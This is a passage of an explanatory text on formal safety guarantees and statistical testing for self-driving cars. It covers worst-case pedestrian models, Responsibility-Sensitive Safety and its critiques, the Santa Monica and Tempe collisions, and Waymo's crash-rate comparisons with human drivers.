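Each row gives a guarantee under a different assumption about the environment. None of these assumptions ensures that a child will keep the stated distance. If a child may step out at any point, the car can rely only on the time the child takes to get from the parked cars into its path. This time is *w*/*u* seconds, where *w* is the sideways distance and *u* is the child's speed. Unless the car can swerve, it must stop within that time of the child's appearance. Otherwise, there is some point along the street where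 the child and the moving car arrive together. The car's speed can therefore be at most 8(*w*/*u* − 0.5) metres per second.

| Sideways distance to the car's path | Child walks at 2 m/s | Child runs at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 2 m | 14 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 3 m | 29 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 4 m | 43 km/h | 14 km/h |

A car usually passes about a metre from parked cars, so no speed above zero is safe in the worst case. Moving towards the middle of the road helps if there is room.

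*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends reachable sets to road users whom the sensors cannot see. The designer must also choose how hard the car brakes in its emergency plans. Gentle braking is more comfortable, but stopping takes longer, so the car has to predict further ahead and the reachable sets grow larger. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. At that rate, the highest speed from which the car can stop within 10 metres is 26 km/h, down from 33 km/h with harder braking.

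### A collision near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in daylight on a dry road. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. The child got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, then crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The board had not yet determined the probable cause.

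Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the child immediately and braked to under 6 mph before contact. If the car braked at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay, these speeds imply that the child appeared about 7 metres ahead, and the car would have needed 7.4 metres to stop. On these figures, it was already in an inevitable collision state when the child came into view, unless it had room to swerve.

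At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped in time. At a constant braking rate, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the two speeds. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 mph to 6, but only 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph. A slower car also travels less far before it starts braking. The result holds for any reaction time and braking rate, provided they are the same at both speeds and the child appears at the same distance. However, driving at 15 mph doesn't guarantee stopping in the worst case. With the half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 6.2 metres to stop, and the child could have appeared at 5.

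Waymo argues, based on its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns what happens after the child appears. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is also investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before then, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

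Whether the car behaved safely also depends on which safety property is used. The car was still moving at contact, so it did not achieve passive safety. It would still satisfy passive orientation safety if the child was out of sight when the car last chose its path and the car could stop within the road it could see.

### When the assumptions are too weak

A car that moves only with a worst-case guarantee might not move at all outside a school at drop-off time. The table of sideways distances applies equally to people standing in full view on the pavement, since any of them could run into the road. The reachable sets of several people soon merge. If two people are 4 metres apart and each has a top speed of 2 metres per second, one or the other could be at any point in the gap after one second.

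In a dense enough crowd, a robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes pointless detours, although a person would get through. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in "Unfreezing the Robot" (2010). They argued that better predictions of each individual would not solve it, because even if everyone's path were known exactly, there might be no gap wide enough for the robot. People get through crowds by making room for one another, so they argued that the planner should model that cooperation. A worst-case guarantee cannot rely on this cooperation, because it must also cover people who refuse to move aside.

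Pek and Althoff describe the same drawback of reachable sets, which can grow until the car has no safe trajectory left. Their fail-safe plans reduce the problem because the car only has to prove that the next part of its intended trajectory is safe and that an escape follows, rather than that the whole trajectory is safe. The Munich drives suggest that this is enough to keep a car moving in most ordinary traffic, but in a dense crowd there may be no escape.

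Proofs of progress also need assumptions about other people. The parked-car model needed one because somebody could stand in the road forever. To prove that their robot could always cross a junction without a collision, Mitsch and colleagues assumed that the obstacle could accelerate and brake but would never fall below a minimum speed. That assumption is reasonable for through traffic but false for a broken-down van.

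### When the assumptions are too strong

Adding assumptions lets the car move again, but it can also allow a dangerous controller to be proved safe. Selvaraj and colleagues show this with a car in which a planner requests an acceleration and a safety controller either passes the request on or brakes. The model assumes that the car always has enough room to stop for an obstacle by braking at 3 m/s². This assumption is meant to exclude only situations that no controller could handle.

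The safety controller is faulty because it checks whether the car could pass the obstacle during the next second at its full acceleration of 2 m/s², but not whether the car could still stop afterwards. Suppose the car is at rest, 1 metre from a stationary obstacle. At full acceleration it would travel exactly 1 metre in that second, reaching the obstacle but not passing it, so the controller approves the planner's request for 1.8 m/s².

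| | At the start | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 0 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Distance to the obstacle | 1 m | 0.1 m |
| Distance needed to stop at 3 m/s² | 0 m | 0.54 m |

On a real road the car now hits the obstacle, because avoiding it would require braking at 16 m/s², twice the rate on the parked-car street. In the model, however, the assumption applies again at the start of every cycle, so an obstacle 10 centimetres ahead has to move to at least 54 centimetres away, and the car drives on. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used, accepts a proof that the car never passes the obstacle.

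In the game, the car's bad move forces its opponent to make a helpful one. The proof succeeds because its loop invariant is only "the car has not passed the obstacle", which is still true at 10 centimetres and 1.8 metres per second. Selvaraj and colleagues require a stronger invariant, such as "the car can still stop before the obstacle". The faulty controller does not preserve this invariant, so the proof correctly fails. More generally, they require every state that the invariant allows to leave the environment free to make certain moves, including staying as it is. For this example, it would also be enough to change the model so that it explicitly allows the obstacle to stay where it is.

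Their second example makes the overly strong assumption that the planner never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its current braking distance. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car cannot pass it in that cycle whatever the safety controller does, and the proof provides no evidence about the controller. Read literally, the assumption even prevents the car from setting off, because a stationary car has a braking distance of zero.

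In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, as with the parked-car street, so no possible behaviour is left to check and the theorem is vacuously true. The problem is harder to notice in Selvaraj and colleagues' examples because each assumption sounds sensible and the model still has behaviours.

An engineer can expose the second fault by replacing the safety controller with one that approves every request. The proof still succeeds, so it cannot depend on the controller. The same test would miss the first fault. With that fault, a controller that approved everything could drive through an obstacle in a single cycle, so the proof would fail, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the original proof was sound.

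## Guarantees that assume reasonable behaviour

Human drivers do not plan for everything that other people could physically do. They pass pedestrians on the pavement because they expect them to stay there, and they follow the car in front without expecting it to stop dead. A verifier can use expectations like these as a proof's assumptions in place of physical limits. The verified car can then move more freely, but the proof no longer covers journeys on which somebody behaves unreasonably.

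The best-known system of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it as an industry-wide standard in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

### A duty of care in five rules

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. Nothing it does can guarantee that nobody will drive into it, and the only way to avoid such positions altogether is to stay in the car park. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a collision and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. In paraphrase, their five rules are:

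1. Do not run into the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a collision without causing another, do so.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic logic, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The permission matters in practice because a car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that reading of "careful" for this reason.

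### The following distance

The first rule becomes the formula for the Vienna Convention's "sufficient distance" with one addition: the follower may accelerate at up to α during its response time δ. The follower's speed is *v*₁, and after δ it brakes at *a*₁ or harder. The leader's speed is *v*₂, and it brakes at no more than *a*₂. The required gap is:

*d* = *v*₁δ + ½αδ² + (*v*₁ + αδ)²/2*a*₁ − *v*₂²/2*a*₂

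If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, α is 2 m/s², *a*₁ is 4 m/s² and *a*₂ is 8 m/s².

- *v*₁δ is the distance the follower covers at its original speed before it responds, 20 metres.
- ½αδ² is the extra distance it covers if it was accelerating, 1 metre.
- (*v*₁ + αδ)²/2*a*₁ is its braking distance from the higher speed of 22 metres per second, 60.5 metres.
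- *v*₂²/2*a*₂ is the leader's braking distance, 25 metres. The formula subtracts it because the leader keeps moving while it brakes.

The total is 56.5 metres. Only the assumption about the leader differs in the next table. The middle row uses the limit that German rules let an automated car assume, according to a presentation by IEEE (2022).

| Hardest braking by the leader | Leader's braking distance | Required gap |
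|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 56.5 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 61.5 m |
| unlimited (it stops dead) | 0 m | 81.5 m |

The proof is valid in every row. But if the follower keeps a gap of 56.5 metres and the leader hits a fallen boulder and stops instantly, the follower can hit the leader at about 51 km/h without breaking the rule.

Assuming unlimited braking would remove this risk, but cars would take up more road space. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,180 cars an hour at the smaller gap and 840 at the larger one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this assumption incompatible with normal traffic, because a driver would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary. They want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

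The follower's braking matters even more. If the follower is guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls from 56.5 metres to about 26, which is less than the 36 metres given by the German rule of thumb (half the speed in km/h).

### Why the follower never hits the leader

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*, and the follower must then make a proper response. For the first δ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than α. After that it must brake at *a*₁ or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is too small.

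The proof that this is enough is by induction, on the assumption that the leader never brakes harder than *a*₂ and never reverses.

- The follower sets off only when the gap is safe, so there is no collision at the start.
- If the gap stays safe from then on, there is never a collision, because the gap has to become dangerous first.
- If it becomes dangerous, the gap at that moment is *d*. The formula already allows for the leader's hardest braking, the follower's delay and its weakest permitted braking, so the follower avoids the leader until the gap is safe or it has stopped.
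- In both cases the follower is back in a situation that the earlier steps cover, and the argument repeats.

When several cars are nearby, the follower works out the proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest. This keeps the calculation small but limits which duties RSS can include. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a duty to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind. That duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and a verifier would then have to consider all the cars together.

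In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff checked the argument in the theorem prover Isabelle and found gaps in it. For example, they say the original proof rules out a collision during a short interval if both cars are braking and the leader is ahead at the start and end. This doesn't follow, because the follower's position can overtake the leader's and fall behind again in between.

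The theorem is still true, and they proved it in about 700 lines with a stronger invariant: the gap is always greater than the follower's braking distance minus the leader's. In the example, this difference is initially 50 − 25 = 25 metres. They also proved that the follower can use its actual acceleration instead of α in the formula. A car travelling at a steady 20 metres per second then needs a gap of only 45 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a separate machine-checked proof for the direction of travel, using KeYmaera X.

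Crisafulli and colleagues list five assumptions behind their result: sensors are perfect, cars accelerate exactly as their software chooses, nothing mistakes a pedestrian for a car, every driver follows the same strategy, and everyone stays in lane. A machine-checked proof removes doubts about the reasoning, but someone still has to justify these assumptions for real roads.

### Avoiding collisions and avoiding blame

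RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, so that a careful driver isn't blamed whenever another car cuts in. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too small, and the one that became too small last determines the proper response. Suppose two cars are level with each other in neighbouring lanes and one drifts towards the other. The sideways distance became too small last, so the drifting car must stop drifting. The other car must still brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another collision. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, this may include breaking rules about lane lines.

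Under RSS, a driver is responsible for a collision if that driver failed to make the proper response. A car that always responds properly is therefore never responsible, but this is true by definition. If the proper response were just to sound the horn, a car that always sounded its horn would never be responsible either. Two other results depend on what the proper response is, and would not hold for the horn rule. If two cars collide in full view of each other, at least one of them failed to respond properly, and if everybody always responds properly, nobody collides.

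Some collisions have no responsible party under these definitions. Suppose a driver is following another car at a safe distance when that car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. RSS allows the follower to assume that the car ahead is not about to hit anything. If the follower cannot stop or swerve in time, neither party to the collision is responsible. The driver who swerved behaved badly but did not hit anyone.

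"No collision" and "no collision for which the car is to blame" are different requirements. The case for the second is that a car can always meet it. Nobody can have a duty to prevent every collision on a shared road, and courts do not expect human drivers to do so. The second requirement also protects people well when most of them behave reasonably.

However, two blameless cars can injure very different numbers of people. Suppose both keep exactly the distances that RSS requires, but one also slows down near playgrounds. If a child runs out, RSS requires each car to avoid the child if it still can, but it does not require either to have been driving slowly enough to do so, unless the parameters include such caution. The ACM's "Avoid harm" principle gives a reason to prefer the slower car, but the blame theorem applies equally to both. Blamelessness is plausibly necessary for ethical driving,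 but a car should also avoid collisions that would be somebody else's fault when doing so requires little sacrifice.

### What drivers can reasonably foresee

Because the guarantees depend on their assumptions, the industry has tried to agree on what to assume. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, covers reasonably foreseeable behaviour, meaning what others might do that a designer should provide for. The IEEE presentation, given while the standard was a draft, defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

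For each of several common driving situations, the standard lists what a designer must make assumptions about. When a car follows another vehicle, the designer must assume a limit on how hard that vehicle brakes. When a car passes a pedestrian or cyclist, the designer must assume limits on how fast that person moves sideways, how quickly they accelerate sideways and how long they take to react. The presentation gives these limits as symbols, and the designer chooses the numbers. IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the working group's page, adds that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system.

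The working group also reviewed research on how fast people move. The next table applies some of its figures to a pedestrian standing 3 metres to the side of a car's path. The car must be able to stop before the pedestrian reaches that path, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s².

| Pedestrian's speed | Where the figure comes from | Car's highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | average at a crosswalk without signals | 43 km/h |
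| 1.8 m/s | average jaywalker in one study | 34 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s | fastest jaywalker in the same study | 4 km/h |
| 12.4 m/s | fastest running jaywalker in the review | 0 km/h |

The last figure is about Usain Bolt's top speed in his 100-metre world record, so a designer could reasonably leave it out. The fastest jaywalker in the earlier study is harder to dismiss, because such people exist and their frequency can be measured. The definition therefore seems to cover them, yet a car that allowed for one at every kerb would hardly move. The word "reasonably" sets no threshold, so somebody has to decide how rare an action must be before a designer may ignore it.

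The phrase also appears in proposed legal requirements. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that an automated system "shall not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. The word "preventable" could help in the playground example, because driving more slowly might have prevented the collision, but the word "cause" raises the question of blame again.

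### Ice, brakes and parked cars

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, tested the formula against more varied conditions. Intel funded the work and employed Weast, so the criticism came from people who wanted RSS to succeed. They found that the RSS formula, like the simpler one without α, can miss a collision during braking if the follower has better brakes than the leader. The theorem is correct, because the original proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader, but it does not apply if an engineer enters figures for a follower that brakes harder. The paper gives a corrected formula.

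Their larger objection is that nobody knows the right values to enter. The leader may have unusually good tyres, and the follower's brakes may be wet or worn. One car may brake on cleared tarmac while the other, slightly to the side, is on ice. They calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a half-second response time and a leader that brakes at up to 9.8 m/s². If the follower can brake at 60% of that rate or better, it needs 40.5 metres. If it is on ice and can manage only 5%, it needs 695 metres.

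Even a huge gap between vehicles may not prevent a collision. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The lead vehicle slides down one side and part of the way up the other, then slides backwards into the follower, which has also lost its grip. This violates the assumption that the lead vehicle never reverses.

A car that always kept hundreds of metres behind the next one would be useless on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to work, into many smaller sets of conditions, each with its own fixed limits and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified which set of conditions it is in. They reject the alternative of putting probabilities into the formula because it would give up much of the benefit of a proof.

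They apply the same idea to a street with parked cars. If a driverless car assumed that a child was waiting behind every one, the result would be "gridlock 24 hours a day". Instead, it could treat the risk as low in the middle of the night and medium when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the road, the car should expect a child to follow and slow to a very low speed.

This is close to how good drivers think, and it lets a reviewer see which assumption was chosen. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, a school and the time of day were available cues. But the proof for the low-risk setting still fails if a child runs out at night without a ball. Koopman and colleagues also left the mathematics of switching between settings for later work.

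### An argument about the word "provably"

The 2024 LessWrong forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, first titled *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, uses RSS to defend the idea of provably safe AI. It proposes building a car in layers, with verified system software at the bottom, sensors whose failure rates engineers have measured, and simple proven code that blocks any action by the neural network that would violate RSS. The post originally claimed that if all cars obeyed the rules, they would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

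One commenter called this a misrepresentation, because roads can be slippery, software can misread the layout of a road, and pedestrians do not follow RSS. The commenter also claimed that RSS did not mention pedestrians but, after others corrected this, conceded that the paper discusses them briefly. The poster replied that the claim was about causing accidents, and changed "have" to "cause". The poster thought a system that had to prevent all harm would need to control everybody else, and that it is enough to guarantee that each party, human or machine, follows rules that minimise foreseeable dangers.

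Another commenter doubted that anyone could define "cause" well enough. If a car skids on spilt oil, the fault may lie with the lorry driver who spilt it. If it skids on ice, the city could have salted the road earlier. The commenter also noted that a company has a financial interest in a definition that blames accidents on others.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made a more general objection. A self-driving car must predict what toddlers, deer, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles will do, and it must also recognise when it sees something unfamiliar. Dietterich thinks it is impossible to guarantee that it will recognise this, and concludes that nobody can prove safety in an open world. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The author agreed and changed the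 title.

The critics were right about the original sentence, since working sensors do not stop a car from sliding on ice. The author's narrower claim is more defensible but weaker than it sounds, because RSS itself defines who is responsible. Another commenter doubted the layer of proven code, expecting it to either restrict the car too much to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The BMW tests and Munich recordings suggest that such a layer can work in ordinary traffic without interfering much, although they also relied on assumptions about lawful behaviour.

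### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the automated system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path.

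At about 70 km/h, a car travels more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car could have stopped in less than 40 metres. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the human safety operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

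RSS would have required the car to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a car to drive at normal speed on the assumption that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. But if the pedestrian enters the road while the car still has room to stop, it must let her pass, even if she has no right of way. A designer can reasonably assume that most people will not jaywalk, but it is much less reasonable to keep relying on that assumption once the sensors detect something crossing the road.

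### Children, animals and insects

RSS also relies on assumptions about how pedestrians start moving. For a pedestrian standing on a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest assuming that she accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate. She would then move at most 50 centimetres, so the car has to stay outside a circle of that radius around her. On its own, this condition allows a car to pass a metre away from her at 50 km/h.

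A child might not stop after half a metre. If a child one metre from the car's path accelerates towards it at 2 m/s² when the car is 13 metres away, they collide one second later. The car brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay, but is still travelling at about 36 km/h when it hits the child. Under the 50-centimetre condition, the child is responsible for failing to stop, and the car is not at fault.

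German law, by contrast, requires drivers to exclude any danger to children by slowing down and being ready to brake, and it generally exempts children under ten from liability for accidents with motor vehicles. With a parameter chosen for adults, RSS would therefore poorly formalise the duty of care it is meant to express. Designers could set stricter values for children, but the car would then have to recognise children reliably or treat every small or unidentified figure as a child.

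The idea of responsibility fits animals even less well. If a dog runs in front of a car that responds properly, only the dog can be responsible under RSS's definitions. But a dog has no duty of care, and while one could blame its owner, a deer has no owner. In these cases it is more useful to ask how much care the car should have taken. To answer that, designers can assume worst-case limits on the animal's speed, which would make the car drive very slowly, or estimate how often animals run out. The IEEE presentation lists pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles, but not animals. According to IEEE, an amendment to the standard adds more situations and road users.

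In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the interests of animals and other sentient beings, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user" in a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reproduces the session report. The experts in the working party noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some pointed out how much depended on the definition and asked whether a car would have to respond to insects.

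The definition of "road user" could make a practical difference even if cars must already detect animals. The British proposal, for instance, would require a system to be free of unreasonable risks to its occupants and other road users. Under that wording, the risk to a dog counts in itself only if the dog is a road user; otherwise, hitting it matters only when doing so endangers people.

A definition covering every animal would be unworkable, because no car can drive through a summer evening without hitting insects. A minimum size would be easy to check but would exclude some animals that many people care about, such as hedgehogs. The regulation could also count all animals as road users and set different duties for different kinds, such as braking for a dog when no vehicle is close behind.

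One proposal for the guidance document that will accompany the regulation divides road users into two classes by how predictable they are. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the first class is people who use the road intentionally and know its rules, and the second is "sentient entities", such as children and animals, that cannot be expected to respond predictably to traffic rules or a vehicle's signals. The manufacturer's safety case, its structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, would have to address both classes and allow for the lower predictability of children and animals where they are relevant to the ODD. A companion proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, would add animals to the guidance document's examples of driving situations and test scenarios.

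This distinction places children among the people whose compliance a designer should not assume, as the Tempe and Santa Monica collisions suggest it should. It works less well for insects, because scientists and philosophers disagree about whether insects are sentient. It also leaves the manufacturer to decide how much allowance is enough. The experts at the May session agreed to discuss the definition again in Brussels in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists the two guidance texts as proposals and records no decision to adopt either.

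## Testing and simulation for rare events

Proofs that rely on assumptions about children, dogs or other drivers do not establish how often those assumptions fail or how often somebody gets hurt as a result. The direct way to measure this is to drive and count the failures and injuries. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a small fleet can drive for years without recording enough of them to estimate a reliable rate.

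### The rule of three

Suppose a car has driven *n* miles without a failure, and every mile independently carries the same unknown probability *p* of one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

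Statisticians call this the rule of three. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic deaths in the United States were then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

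Each death during testing increases the number of miles required. After one death the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3. Estimating the death rate takes even more miles. The relative 95% margin of error on a count of *k* deaths is roughly 1.96/√*k*, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

The calculation also treats all miles alike. Suppose one mile in a thousand is foggy. A clean record of 275 million miles then includes only 275,000 miles in fog, and the bound for fog is 3/275,000, or about 1.09 deaths per 100,000 miles. A car that was perfect in clear weather but killed people in fog at a thousand times the average human rate would still have a 5% chance of that clean record. Establishing the original bound for fog takes 275 million foggy miles, or about 275 billion miles in total, which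 is roughly what all vehicles in the United States drive in a month. A company could shorten the test by sending its cars to foggy places, but fog is only one of many conditions, and the company can't arrange for others, such as deer crossing the road, to occur at their natural rate.

Strictly, the bound also applies only to one version of the software. An update can introduce a fault that miles driven on earlier versions could not have revealed, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses.

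### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before driverless taxis. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical systems need failure rates on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours of operation without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one machine or 34 years for a thousand.

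Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no statistical method avoids this. Engineers usually hoped to avoid it through redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million. But if just 1% of the first program's failures coincide with a failure of the second, the joint rate is one in a million, a hundred times higher. To confirm independence at this level, an engineer would have to observe joint failures, which takes as long as the original test.

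Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record should lead somebody to believe. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and suppose the observer starts by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). The chance that the machine survives another *t* hours is then:

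∫ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run without failure for some length of time has an even chance of running that long again. After a thousand hours, its chance of running for another billion is about one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims extremely high reliability after a test of practical length must have believed most of the claim before the test began.

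### Starting with some evidence

Sometimes people do have good reasons for confidence beforehand, such as a proof about part of the software, track tests, or the record of a similar vehicle. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), showed how to use such evidence cautiously. In a simple version of their method, the assessor makes only one statement, that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit this statement. These put probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the rest on a rate just above the target *p*. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the car meets the target is:

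θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*))

The table gives the distance needed for 95% confidence when the target is the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's example and ε is a tenth of that rate.

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required distance from 275 million miles to just over a quarter of that. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more miles than the rule of three requires, because the method assumes the worst about the remaining 50%.

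The result depends on whether the assessor can justify θ. A proof of safe following distance supports a high value only if its assumptions about other drivers are realistic, and the road test should check those assumptions, among other things. An assessor who is wrong to start at 90% cannot discover the mistake from the formula.

### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo reports that its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's example. The fleet drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The next table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Some of the counts are derived from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are standard Poisson intervals,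 calculated here from the counts, treating the human figures as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
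| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

Differences this large are not plausibly due to chance, but they could come from an error in the human column, so most of the serious argument is about how to build that column.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and estimates of total mileage for the areas where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They then made three choices that change the result considerably.

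They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because fleets also record crashes by vehicle. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has the same rate of one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash per 200 miles.

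The human benchmark for injury crashes also includes an estimate of those that drivers never report to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of all injury crashes. This correction raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower than the uncorrected human rate. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction.

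Finally, they gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. They could not adjust for time of day, since the mileage figures are annual averages.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that insurers fund, builds its benchmark differently. The researchers read the narratives that companies file with NHTSA about each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of 736 crashes. They excluded, for example, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. They then compared Waymo's 64 driverless crashes that passed this test, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, with police records for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was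 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The two studies agree closely on injuries overall, although their underlying rates are very different.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas, Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| All areas, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| San Francisco, Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
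| San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

Waymo's human crash rate for San Francisco is five times as high as the rate from Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's figure includes a correction for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy streets, while Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. Each team treated robotaxis and human drivers as consistently as it could, so the percentages are more trustworthy than the rates. Comparing Waymo's rate from one row with the human rate from another would be misleading.

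### What researchers still dispute

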